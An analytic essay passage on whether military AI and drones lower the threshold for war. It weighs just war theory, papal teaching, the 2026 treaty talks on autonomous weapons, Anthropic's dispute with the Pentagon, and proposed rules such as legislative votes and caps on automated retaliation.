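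Whether it is acceptable to use targeting software depends on where it is used as well as how accurate it is. Suppose software correctly labels 99% of fighters and 99% of civilians. In a town of 10,000 people with 100 fighters, it identifies 99 of the fighters but also labels 99 of the 9,900 civilians as fighters, so half of the people it marks for attack are civilians. In a trench that holds only 1,000 soldiers, the same software marks 990 people, all of them soldiers. Someone who knows the place therefore has to decide whether to use the software there. Even in the trench, a soldier who surrenders or falls wounded is no longer a legitimate target.

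Just war theorists also care about what an attacker intends. The principle of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, allows a person to cause harm they foresee through an otherwise acceptable act, provided that they don't intend the harm or use it as the means to their goal, and that the goal is important enough to justify it. A machine intends nothing, so the principle can apply only to its users. A commander who sends a weapon against tanks, knowing that it sometimes mistakes buses for tanks, foresees deaths on buses without intending them. Whether the attack is permissible then depends on how often the weapon makes that mistake and how many buses are nearby, so a commander who knows neither can't apply the principle.

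Legitimate authority gets less attention. Lóránt (2025), in *Mesterséges intelligencia és legitim autoritás a modern hadviselésben* ("Artificial intelligence and legitimate authority in modern warfare"), reconsiders it in light of the war in Ukraine, emphasizing accountability and transparency. Augustine wrote that the power to declare war should belong to those with supreme authority. If an automated system answered a cyberattack with an act of war, the government could argue that it made the decision when it wrote the system's instructions. That argument holds for situations the instructions anticipated, but the government would not have authorized the system's response to an event it did not foresee.

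### Applying the criteria as they are

Stimson argues that the principles endure and only their application has to account for new technology. He compares abuse of the theory to counterfeit money, which governments fight by enforcing standards, not by abolishing money. The Jesuit theologian John Courtney Murray argued similarly about the Second World War, writing that people also violate the Ten Commandments but are still bound by them. The Washington Stand, a conservative Christian news site, argues that last resort becomes "more indispensable, not less" if AI lowers the threshold for conflict.

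The theory also has some room for new weapons. The Catechism makes "the power of modern means of destruction" an important part of judging whether a war would do more harm than good, so a government can take drone swarms into account without a new criterion.

This is a good defence of the theory as a way to judge wars. It is less convincing as an account of what restrains them, because no society relies on the commandments alone to prevent murder. The fear of losing their own soldiers has also restrained governments, and machines weaken that fear.

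Stimson also does more than apply the old criteria. He proposes five commitments for military AI, including that systems be explainable enough for people to review them meaningfully. An unexplainable system that attacked a real tank in an empty field could satisfy both distinction and proportionality, yet Stimson would forbid its use. He therefore disagrees with the Foreign Policy article less than it first appears.

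### Rules for force short of war

Daniel Brunstetter and Megan Braun argued in *The Implications of Drones on the Just War Tradition* (2011) that drones affect the principle of last resort in opposite ways. A leader with a just cause can use drones to respond on a small scale and so put off a large war. But leaders may also come to see drone strikes as something less than war, to which the principle doesn't apply.

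In 2013 Brunstetter and Braun proposed separate principles for limited force, such as single strikes and no-fly zones. They called these principles *jus ad vim* (roughly, justice in the use of force), a term they took from the philosopher Michael Walzer. Under these principles, governments could use limited force somewhat earlier than they could go to war, but would first have to consider the probability of escalation. For example, a strike that would probably prevent 50 deaths might also have a 2% chance of starting a war that would kill 10,000 people. The expected loss from that war is 200 lives, so the strike would be hard to justify even if it killed few people directly.

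The philosopher Helen Frowe replied that the new principles are redundant, because ordinary proportionality already includes the risk of a wider war. She has a point, since an honest leader who used the old test would reject the same strike. But a leader who doesn't think of a strike as war may never apply a test meant for wars. Harold Koh's argument that bombing Libya didn't amount to "hostilities" was about a statute, but it shows how easily officials can put an air campaign in a lesser category.

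The proposal could make the problem worse by relaxing last resort. If machines make limited force easy, and governments may use it before they have exhausted the alternatives, governments will have a moral and a practical reason to strike sooner. It would be safer to keep last resort as it is and also require the escalation test and a review of the whole campaign.

### Killing without risk

The American legal scholar Paul Kahn raised a more radical doubt in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002), three years after NATO bombed Yugoslavia without losing anyone to enemy fire. Most soldiers, Kahn notes, have done nothing to deserve death. Many are conscripts, and few had any say in the war. He argues that they may still kill each other because each side is defending itself against the other. If one side can kill without risk to itself, this justification disappears. Its forces are then in the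 position of police officers, and may not kill people just for wearing an enemy uniform.

Kahn's argument would forbid many attacks that the traditional rules allow, such as bombing a barracks full of sleeping conscripts when the enemy can't harm the attacking air force.

One objection is that people may also kill to defend others. A Russian gun crew may pose no danger to a Ukrainian drone pilot, but it endangers the residents of the town it is shelling. The pilot has no duty to move within range of the gun before destroying it. Armies have also long used archers, snipers and artillery to kill from relative safety. Kahn can answer that a sniper belongs to an army that is at risk as a whole, whereas a fully automated force might have nobody at risk. But even if the force defending the town had nobody at risk, the residents would still need it to stop the shelling.

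Kahn's argument is much stronger when the targets threaten nobody with violence. In 2025 an American official reportedly argued that the people on suspected drug boats couldn't endanger US forces, so attacks on them needed no vote in Congress. For Kahn, the same fact would count against the attacks, because if the people on board pose no military threat, stopping them is police work, and police don't normally kill suspected smugglers on sight. The Trump administration answers that the drugs kill Americans, but police would still have to establish that a boat was carrying drugs and try to arrest its crew.

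### What the pope wrote

In paragraph 192 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV writes that "it is important to reaffirm" that just war theory is "now outdated", because people have too often used it "to justify any kind of war" (reproduced in CCJR, 2026). He makes an exception for "the right to self-defense in the strictest sense", and adds that humanity has better tools, such as dialogue, diplomacy and forgiveness.

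The word "reaffirm" implies that this judgment isn't new. Leo's footnote cites *Fratelli Tutti*, a 2020 encyclical in which Pope Francis complained that governments had claimed that every war of recent decades was justified. Francis accepted that countries may defend themselves under rigorous conditions, but warned against stretching this right to cover "preventive" attacks.

In June, Leo gave journalists another reason, saying that the theory dates from centuries when people couldn't imagine today's weapons or their destructive power. That reason applies better to nuclear weapons than to AI-guided ones, which supporters value for their precision. His main complaint about military AI is that it makes force too easy to use.

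The paragraphs on AI anticipate much of the Foreign Policy article. Leo warns that AI will make conflict faster and more impersonal, lower the threshold for violence and reduce victims to data. He also writes, "It is much easier to start a war than to stop it", though there he is discussing long conflicts in general. He says that the growing ease of using autonomous weapons "violates" the principle of last resort. This goes too far, because an easy option violates the principle only when someone takes it too soon. Stimson more carefully says that last resort becomes "less restraining".

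Catholics disagree about how much of just war theory Leo rejected. Word on Fire's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ and the Just War Theory* describes the sentence as a step away from almost two millennia of Church history and from Leo's Augustinian tradition. Aleteia's *the pope says just war theory is over* (2026) defends it as a considered judgment within that tradition. Albert's *A Catholic Security Scholar’s Case for Responsible Military AI* (2026) doubts that the theory is outdated and argues that democracies must be ready to use AI responsibly in war to protect the human dignity that Leo defends.

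The theologian Tobias Winright (2026) denies that Leo abandoned the theory. In *Did Pope Leo actually reject just war theory?*, he notes that the encyclical relies on last resort and proportionality, and that Leo insists that those who select targets must not confuse combatants with non-combatants. Winright also quotes the theologian Anna Rowlands, who helped present the encyclical at the Vatican. She says that it "doesn't completely repudiate" the theory but puts it in a wider context of building peace.

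Winright's reading fits the text better than reading it as a complete rejection of just war theory, but Leo's sentence still seems to narrow the theory. Augustine described a just war as one that avenges wrongs. A strict self-defence standard rules out such wars, and might also rule out wars to protect foreigners from massacre. Winright points out that John Paul II called it "legitimate and even obligatory" to disarm an aggressor who threatens a civilian population, once other efforts have failed. Leo's sentence leaves open whether that is still the Church's view.

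Stimson is right that abuse doesn't refute a doctrine, but Leo could also be making a point about the phrase's effects. If leaders mostly talk about "just war" to justify wars they have already chosen, retiring the phrase might do some good even if every criterion in the theory is correct. But leaders can abuse "self-defence" just as easily, and Vladimir Putin invoked it when he invaded Ukraine in 2022. Someone would still have to separate real self-defence from the pretext. The Tablet's *Just war in the age of AI* (2026) points out that calling the theory outdated doesn't remove the question of when self-defence permits armed force. Any answer to that question would need criteria much like those of just war theory.

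### Is there a duty to use safer weapons?

The philosopher Bradley Strawser saw low risk to soldiers as a reason to use drones. In *Moral Predators* (2010), he argued that someone who orders another person to pursue a worthwhile goal must not expose them to lethal risk, unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means can't. Armies already follow this principle when they send a robot to defuse a bomb. He concluded that if a war is just, and a drone can do a crewed aircraft's job equally well without more harm to others, a commander has a duty to send the drone.

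The duty covers only soldiers who are fighting justly. An army in an unjust war shouldn't be attacking at all, and having weapons that keep its own soldiers safe doesn't change that. Strawser was defending remotely operated drones, and he treated weapons that choose their own targets as a separate and more troubling case. To extend his argument to those weapons, an army would at least have to show that they protect civilians as well as a human operator would.

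Even opponents of autonomous weapons accept part of his premise. *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026), from the US Conference of Catholic Bishops, calls reducing the risk to soldiers "a laudable goal", but warns that removing human agency creates an illusion of cheaper war, which makes it easier to decide to fight.

This doesn't directly contradict Strawser, who is discussing how to fight a particular just war, while the bishops are concerned with how many wars there will be. The two views conflict only if endangering soldiers in just wars is an acceptable way to prevent unjust ones.

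Simple arithmetic can make using drones look acceptable. Suppose that, over several decades, a country without drones fights two just wars, losing 5,000 soldiers in each, and one unjust war that kills 20,000 foreigners. With drones, it loses only 1,000 soldiers in each just war but fights a second unjust war as deadly as the first. The drones have saved 8,000 of its soldiers and led to 20,000 more foreign deaths.

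But a government that accepted this argument would withhold equipment that could save a soldier's life in a just war, so that some later government might hesitate over a different war. The same reasoning would allow it to deny her body armour. Strawser similarly replies that the objection would count against almost any technology that gives an army an advantage, and that speculation about future wars doesn't cancel what commanders owe their soldiers now.

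The threshold argument is also of little use to a commander once a war has begun, because sending pilots into danger can no longer prevent it. It matters more when a legislature decides which weapons to buy or what a president must do before using them. A binding vote or a war tax could make leaders cautious without killing any soldiers. If such measures work, relying on casualties to restrain leaders exposes soldiers to the unnecessary risk that Strawser condemns.

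The argument that safer weapons lower the threshold for war doesn't justify endangering soldiers in just wars, but it does mean that a government that adopts such weapons has a duty to make war harder to start in some other way. If nothing else restrained leaders, the case for endangering soldiers to prevent wars would be harder to dismiss.

Strawser's argument is strong in Ukraine's case, because Ukraine is defending itself and has few soldiers to spare. Russia started the war, so cheap drones can't have tempted Ukraine to do so. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* asks how a country in this position should balance survival and ethics. Under traditional *jus in bello*, the same rules of conduct bind both sides, whichever has the just cause. Ukraine's right to defend itself is a strong reason to keep its soldiers out of danger, but it doesn't permit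 the use of weapons that can't distinguish soldiers from civilians.

### Just wars that governments avoid

A high threshold for force can also prevent wars that would be just. In 1994, extremists in Rwanda killed at least 500,000 people, most of them Tutsi, in about 100 days. They murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers on the first day of the genocide. Belgium pulled out its troops, and the United Nations Security Council cut the peacekeeping force to a few hundred. The United States had lost 18 soldiers in Somalia six months earlier and was reluctant to take on another mission in Africa.

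Making force easier to use makes both just and unjust wars more likely, so its overall effect depends on the proportion of each. Suppose each additional just war saves 50,000 lives on balance, while each additional unjust war takes 30,000. Making force easier to use then saves lives overall only if more than 37.5% of the additional wars are just.

Nobody knows the real share, but there are reasons for doubt. American drone strikes under Obama became more frequent before elections, which suggests that leaders use some of their extra freedom for their own benefit. Governments stayed out of Rwanda because they had few interests there, which drones wouldn't have changed.

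Drones might not have helped much in Rwanda either. They could perhaps have destroyed the transmitters of the radio station inciting the killers. But many of the killers used machetes, at roadblocks and in villages, close to their victims. The few hundred peacekeepers who stayed protected thousands of people largely by guarding them in person, which put the peacekeepers in danger.

NATO's intervention in Kosovo is a better example of what air power can do when it is safe for the side using it. The bombing helped force Serbian troops out, and most refugees then went home. During the bombing, however, Serbian forces drove hundreds of thousands of Kosovo Albanians from the province, and NATO had no soldiers on the ground to stop them.

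## Would the proposed rules keep war hard to start?

The Foreign Policy article doesn't call for a ban on military AI. According to Welingelichte Kringen, its authors want governments to meet five conditions:

1. A human makes the final decision on lethal force.
2. People can reconstruct afterwards what an AI system did.
3. Designers, commanders and users remain demonstrably responsible.
4. Designers build the protection of civilians into the system from the start.
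5. The appearance of a quick, risk-free military solution doesn't crowd out diplomacy and de-escalation.

The article's worries are about cost, distance, speed and, in the Dutch headline at least, duration. The conditions match them unevenly.

| Condition | Worry it addresses | Effect on the decision to go to war |
|---|---|---|
| Human final decision | Speed, some of the distance | Small, unless a machine could otherwise start the fighting |
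| Reconstruction | Distance | Indirect, if leaders expect the records to come out |
| Responsibility | Distance | Small, because the list stops at commanders |
| Civilian protection | None of them directly | Could make a war easier to justify |
| Room for diplomacy | Cost and duration | Direct, but with no means of enforcement |

None of the first four rules gives the attacker more to lose by going to war. Suppose a president orders a month of drone strikes on a country that can't hit back. A pilot approves every strike, the drones keep full records, a named officer is accountable for each attack, and the software steers strikes away from civilians. The campaign follows all four rules, and the president still puts no soldiers at risk.

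The first condition could slow a war, but the attack on Iran was very fast even with officers approving the strikes. The condition also covers only lethal force. When two navies' uncrewed boats meet in a strait, the first shot may hit a boat with nobody on board, so no human would have to approve it. The condition would apply only once a boat was about to attack a crewed ship, and only if the boat's software could detect that the ship was crewed.

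Attacks are hardest to reconstruct for the weapons where reconstruction matters most, such as drones that fly under jamming with no link to a pilot. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that nobody can verify what these drones saw or targeted, even after the strike. That is slightly too strong, since Ukrainian experts recovered code from crashed Molniya drones, but a drone that hits its target usually destroys its memory. Good records could also help prevent a war by letting a government show a rival that an attack was a malfunction. But the government would have to give the country it had just attacked details of how its weapons work, within hours.

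The third condition covers designers, commanders and users, but not the politician who chose to fight. Golubovsky complained about this in Argumenty Nedeli, and on this point he is right. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants to extend liability to the companies that build the systems. That would give them a reason to make targeting safer, but they have no say in whether a government goes to war.

Protecting civilians by design has technical limits. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) warn in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* that complex systems can behave in ways nobody programmed, which could lead to unreliable intelligence or inaccurate targeting. They therefore want oversight throughout a system's life as well as constraints on its design.

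If the condition succeeds in reducing civilian deaths, it could also make war more likely. In the bargaining model's starting case, the attacker's cost of war is 0.2 and the risk of war is 25%. Part of that cost may be the outrage a leader expects over civilian deaths. If better targeting reduced the cost to 0.15, the risk would rise to about 31%. Expected civilian deaths would still fall as long as the software cut the deaths in each war by more than a fifth, so the higher risk is not a reason to drop the condition.

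Only the fifth condition is about the decision to go to war, and it is the vaguest. It doesn't specify who must do what before a government may attack.

### What the treaty talks decided

The main international talks on autonomous weapons have taken place since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states and restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs. Reuters reported in March 2026 that states were working on a non-binding text that might lead to negotiations on prohibitions and regulations (Le Poidevin, 2026).

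The draft's central standard, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", was looser than the article's first condition. For a gun that shoots down missiles, appropriate control might mean that an officer switches it on and watches, without deciding on each shot.

A United Nations transcript records that the expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Glavcom, relaying The Washington Post, describes how the text lost several provisions on the last day. Over about 15 hours behind closed doors, the American and Russian delegations secured the removal of:

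- a rule that a human must check military targets identified by AI before a strike
- requirements that systems work predictably and reliably
- a requirement to take ethical considerations into account.

Each delegation had about ten lawyers, twice as many as other countries, and proposed changes faster than smaller delegations could respond. The account comes from three unnamed people who knew about the meetings. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, reports that participants had already noticed in January that wording on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. Delegates must have put some of it back before September, but the article's second condition requires traceability.

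Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch warned that weak rules could let machines make life-and-death decisions without human control, leading to more civilian deaths and less accountability. The two countries changed a UN draft, not their own laws, though Glavcom reported this in its headline as a change to the rules for using weapons. American policy may change too. In June Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days, but it had not published a new version by late September.

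The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked it to move towards a binding treaty. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wanted bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on weapons whose users can't understand, predict and control them, according to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026).

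Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots announced in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* that 98 states backed such rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the 98 as either supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. CNA's *AI arms safety* (2026) lists Israel as an opponent as well.

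The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The most detailed account of the last night of the talks is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), a newsletter article from Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. At about two in the morning, the draft text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions.

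The experts have until the end of 2028 to write an instrument, and states will decide only then whether to make it binding. JURIST reports that conference president Julien Thöni of Switzerland and his government called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Human Rights Watch called the result disappointing, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).

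The group's new mandate goes further than its previous one, which was to "consider and formulate" a set of elements of an instrument (quoted in United Nations, 2025). The group now has to write the instrument itself. But either the United States or Russia can still block the result in 2028.

Even the treaty that most states wanted would have done little to keep war hard to start. It would have covered autonomous weapons, but not remotely piloted ones such as the American drones that struck Pakistan. The CCW also exists to restrict weapons that are excessively injurious or indiscriminate, so it deals with how states fight. The law on whether they may fight is mainly in the UN Charter, which forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. That ban applies however easy force is to use, but governments that want to attack already find ways around it.

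### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026 the AI company Anthropic tried to impose something like the article's first condition by contract. The Pentagon already used the company's Claude models and wanted permission to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued on 26 February that current models were not reliable enough to power such weapons. He accepted that the weapons might eventually be important for defence, and offered to help with research to make them more reliable.

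The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for either use, but that a supplier shouldn't decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually meant for firms with ties to foreign adversaries, and Anthropic sued.

The war on Iran began the next day. According to Glavcom, the US military used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about a thousand targets in the first 24 hours. As far as anyone has shown, this was consistent with Anthropic's rule, because officers approved the strikes. A company can refuse to support weapons that operate without human control and still help a government fight faster than any before it.

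A refusal by one company also has little effect if a competitor will do the work. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. The published wording bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon could therefore loosen this limit by relaxing its policy.

### Requiring a vote

If safer weapons remove one of leaders' reasons to hesitate before using force, the most direct remedy is to add a new one. A legislature could insist on voting before any significant use of force, whether or not the country's own soldiers are in danger.

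The American senators Chris Murphy, Mike Lee and Bernie Sanders proposed a version of this in 2021, but their bill didn't pass. It defined "hostilities" as any use of lethal or potentially lethal force by or against US forces, including force used remotely or intermittently. It would have cut the time a president can fight without authorisation from 60 days to 20, and automatically ended funding after that. The definition would have ruled out the arguments that officials used over Libya and the boat strikes.

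Twenty days is still a long time in a war with AI-assisted targeting. The United States hit 500 targets a day early in the Iran war. At that rate, it could hit 10,000 before Congress had to vote. A stronger rule would require Congress to vote before the fighting starts, with an exception for repelling an attack.

Legislators might not refuse to authorize a war. Machines remove some of the suffering that Kant expected to make citizens hesitate, but Walsh and Schulzke's experiments suggest that people also object to war for reasons other than the risk of deaths on their own side.

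Legislatures have voted both for and against military action. In August 2013 the British House of Commons rejected military action in Syria by 285 votes to 272, although the planned strikes were limited and posed little risk to British forces. Barack Obama then asked Congress to approve American strikes, but dropped the plan when Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons. Yet in October 2002 Congress authorised the invasion of Iraq by large majorities, despite the obvious danger to American soldiers. A required vote makes leaders defend a war in public, and some of them will defend a bad war successfully. It would not restrain a leader like Vladimir Putin, whose parliament doesn't refuse him.

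### Limits on automated retaliation

A vote can't happen fast enough to restrain an automated system that reacts in seconds. Governments could let such systems intercept incoming weapons but require a human to approve any attack on whoever launched them.

They could also cap the number of automated replies. Suppose that each response is 1.2 times as forceful as the last, as in the earlier example, but B allows its system only two automated replies before an officer has to step in. The exchange then goes like this:

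| Move | Force, relative to the first incident |
|---|---|
| A's first move | 1 |
| B's first automated reply | 1.2 |
| A's response | 1.44 |
| B's second automated reply | 1.73 |
| A's response | 2.07 |
| B's system waits for an officer | – |

The exchange stops at about twice the original force, without any agreement from A. This works only if A's system is merely reacting. If A is attacking on purpose, it will keep attacking while B's officer reads the alert.

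Some limits would prevent the first mistake. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which barred their ships from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. In the strait, a rule against pointing targeting radar at another navy's boats might have stopped the exchange before anyone fired, if both navies had written it into their software.

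Hotlines would help after an incident by letting leaders explain their military moves to each other. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after messages had taken hours to get through during the Cuban Missile Crisis. In 1967, when Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS Liberty, Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the area were only going to help the ship. A computer tracking those aircraft would have recorded their speed and direction, but not their purpose.

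A telephone call cannot interrupt an exchange that is over in 65 seconds, but it could stop leaders from treating the exchange as a decision to go to war, especially if both sides' systems had paused. The call only helps if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### If only one side holds back

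The main objection to all such rules is that a government that restrains itself may invite attack by a rival that doesn't. Suppose a rule requires an officer to approve each shot, which takes five seconds, and 20 drones will reach a ship within a minute. The crew can shoot at only 12 of them, so the other eight get through, and an enemy that knew about the rule would send enough drones to exceed that limit.

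Recent history gives the objection some support. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have decided to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they fear an attack by Russia, which never joined it. But Richard Lennane, an ICRC disarmament adviser quoted by Glavcom, says global treaties can change how weapons are used, as they did with chemical weapons and anti-personnel mines.

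The objection is strongest against rules that slow down defence and much weaker against rules about starting a war. A country can require a parliamentary vote before its government attacks another country and still leave the ship's guns fully automatic. Even the article's first condition, read literally, would let the guns fire automatically at an uncrewed drone, because shooting it down kills nobody.

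Requiring the legislature to vote before a war could still weaken deterrence, because an enemy might attack an ally in the hope that the legislature will refuse to send help. The legislature could reduce this risk by authorising the defence of treaty allies in advance, but a president might then describe an unnecessary war as defence.

For limits on the weapons themselves, the usual reply is that rivals should accept the same limits and check each other's compliance. The checks don't have to be perfect. Suppose a government would gain 3 points by cheating unnoticed and lose 10 by getting caught. Cheating would leave it worse off on average if the chance of detection exceeded 3/13, or about 23%. But if secret automation could win a war, the gain might be 30 points, and the chance of detection would have to exceed 75%.

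Inspectors would struggle to verify a ban on software, because a drone that waits for a pilot's command during an inspection could be made autonomous by an update that evening. Governments might do better to regulate features that others can see. For example, if a rule required every attack drone to carry a working control link, the missing antennas on the Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia would have revealed a breach, though only after the attack.

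A rule on distance would be even easier to monitor. If two rivals kept their armed drones 50 km apart in peacetime, each could watch for violations with its own radar and would have roughly 20 minutes before the other's drones arrived. That would give officers time to telephone before anyone died. The rule would not help against missiles or cyberattacks, and it is too late to introduce one along the front in Ukraine.
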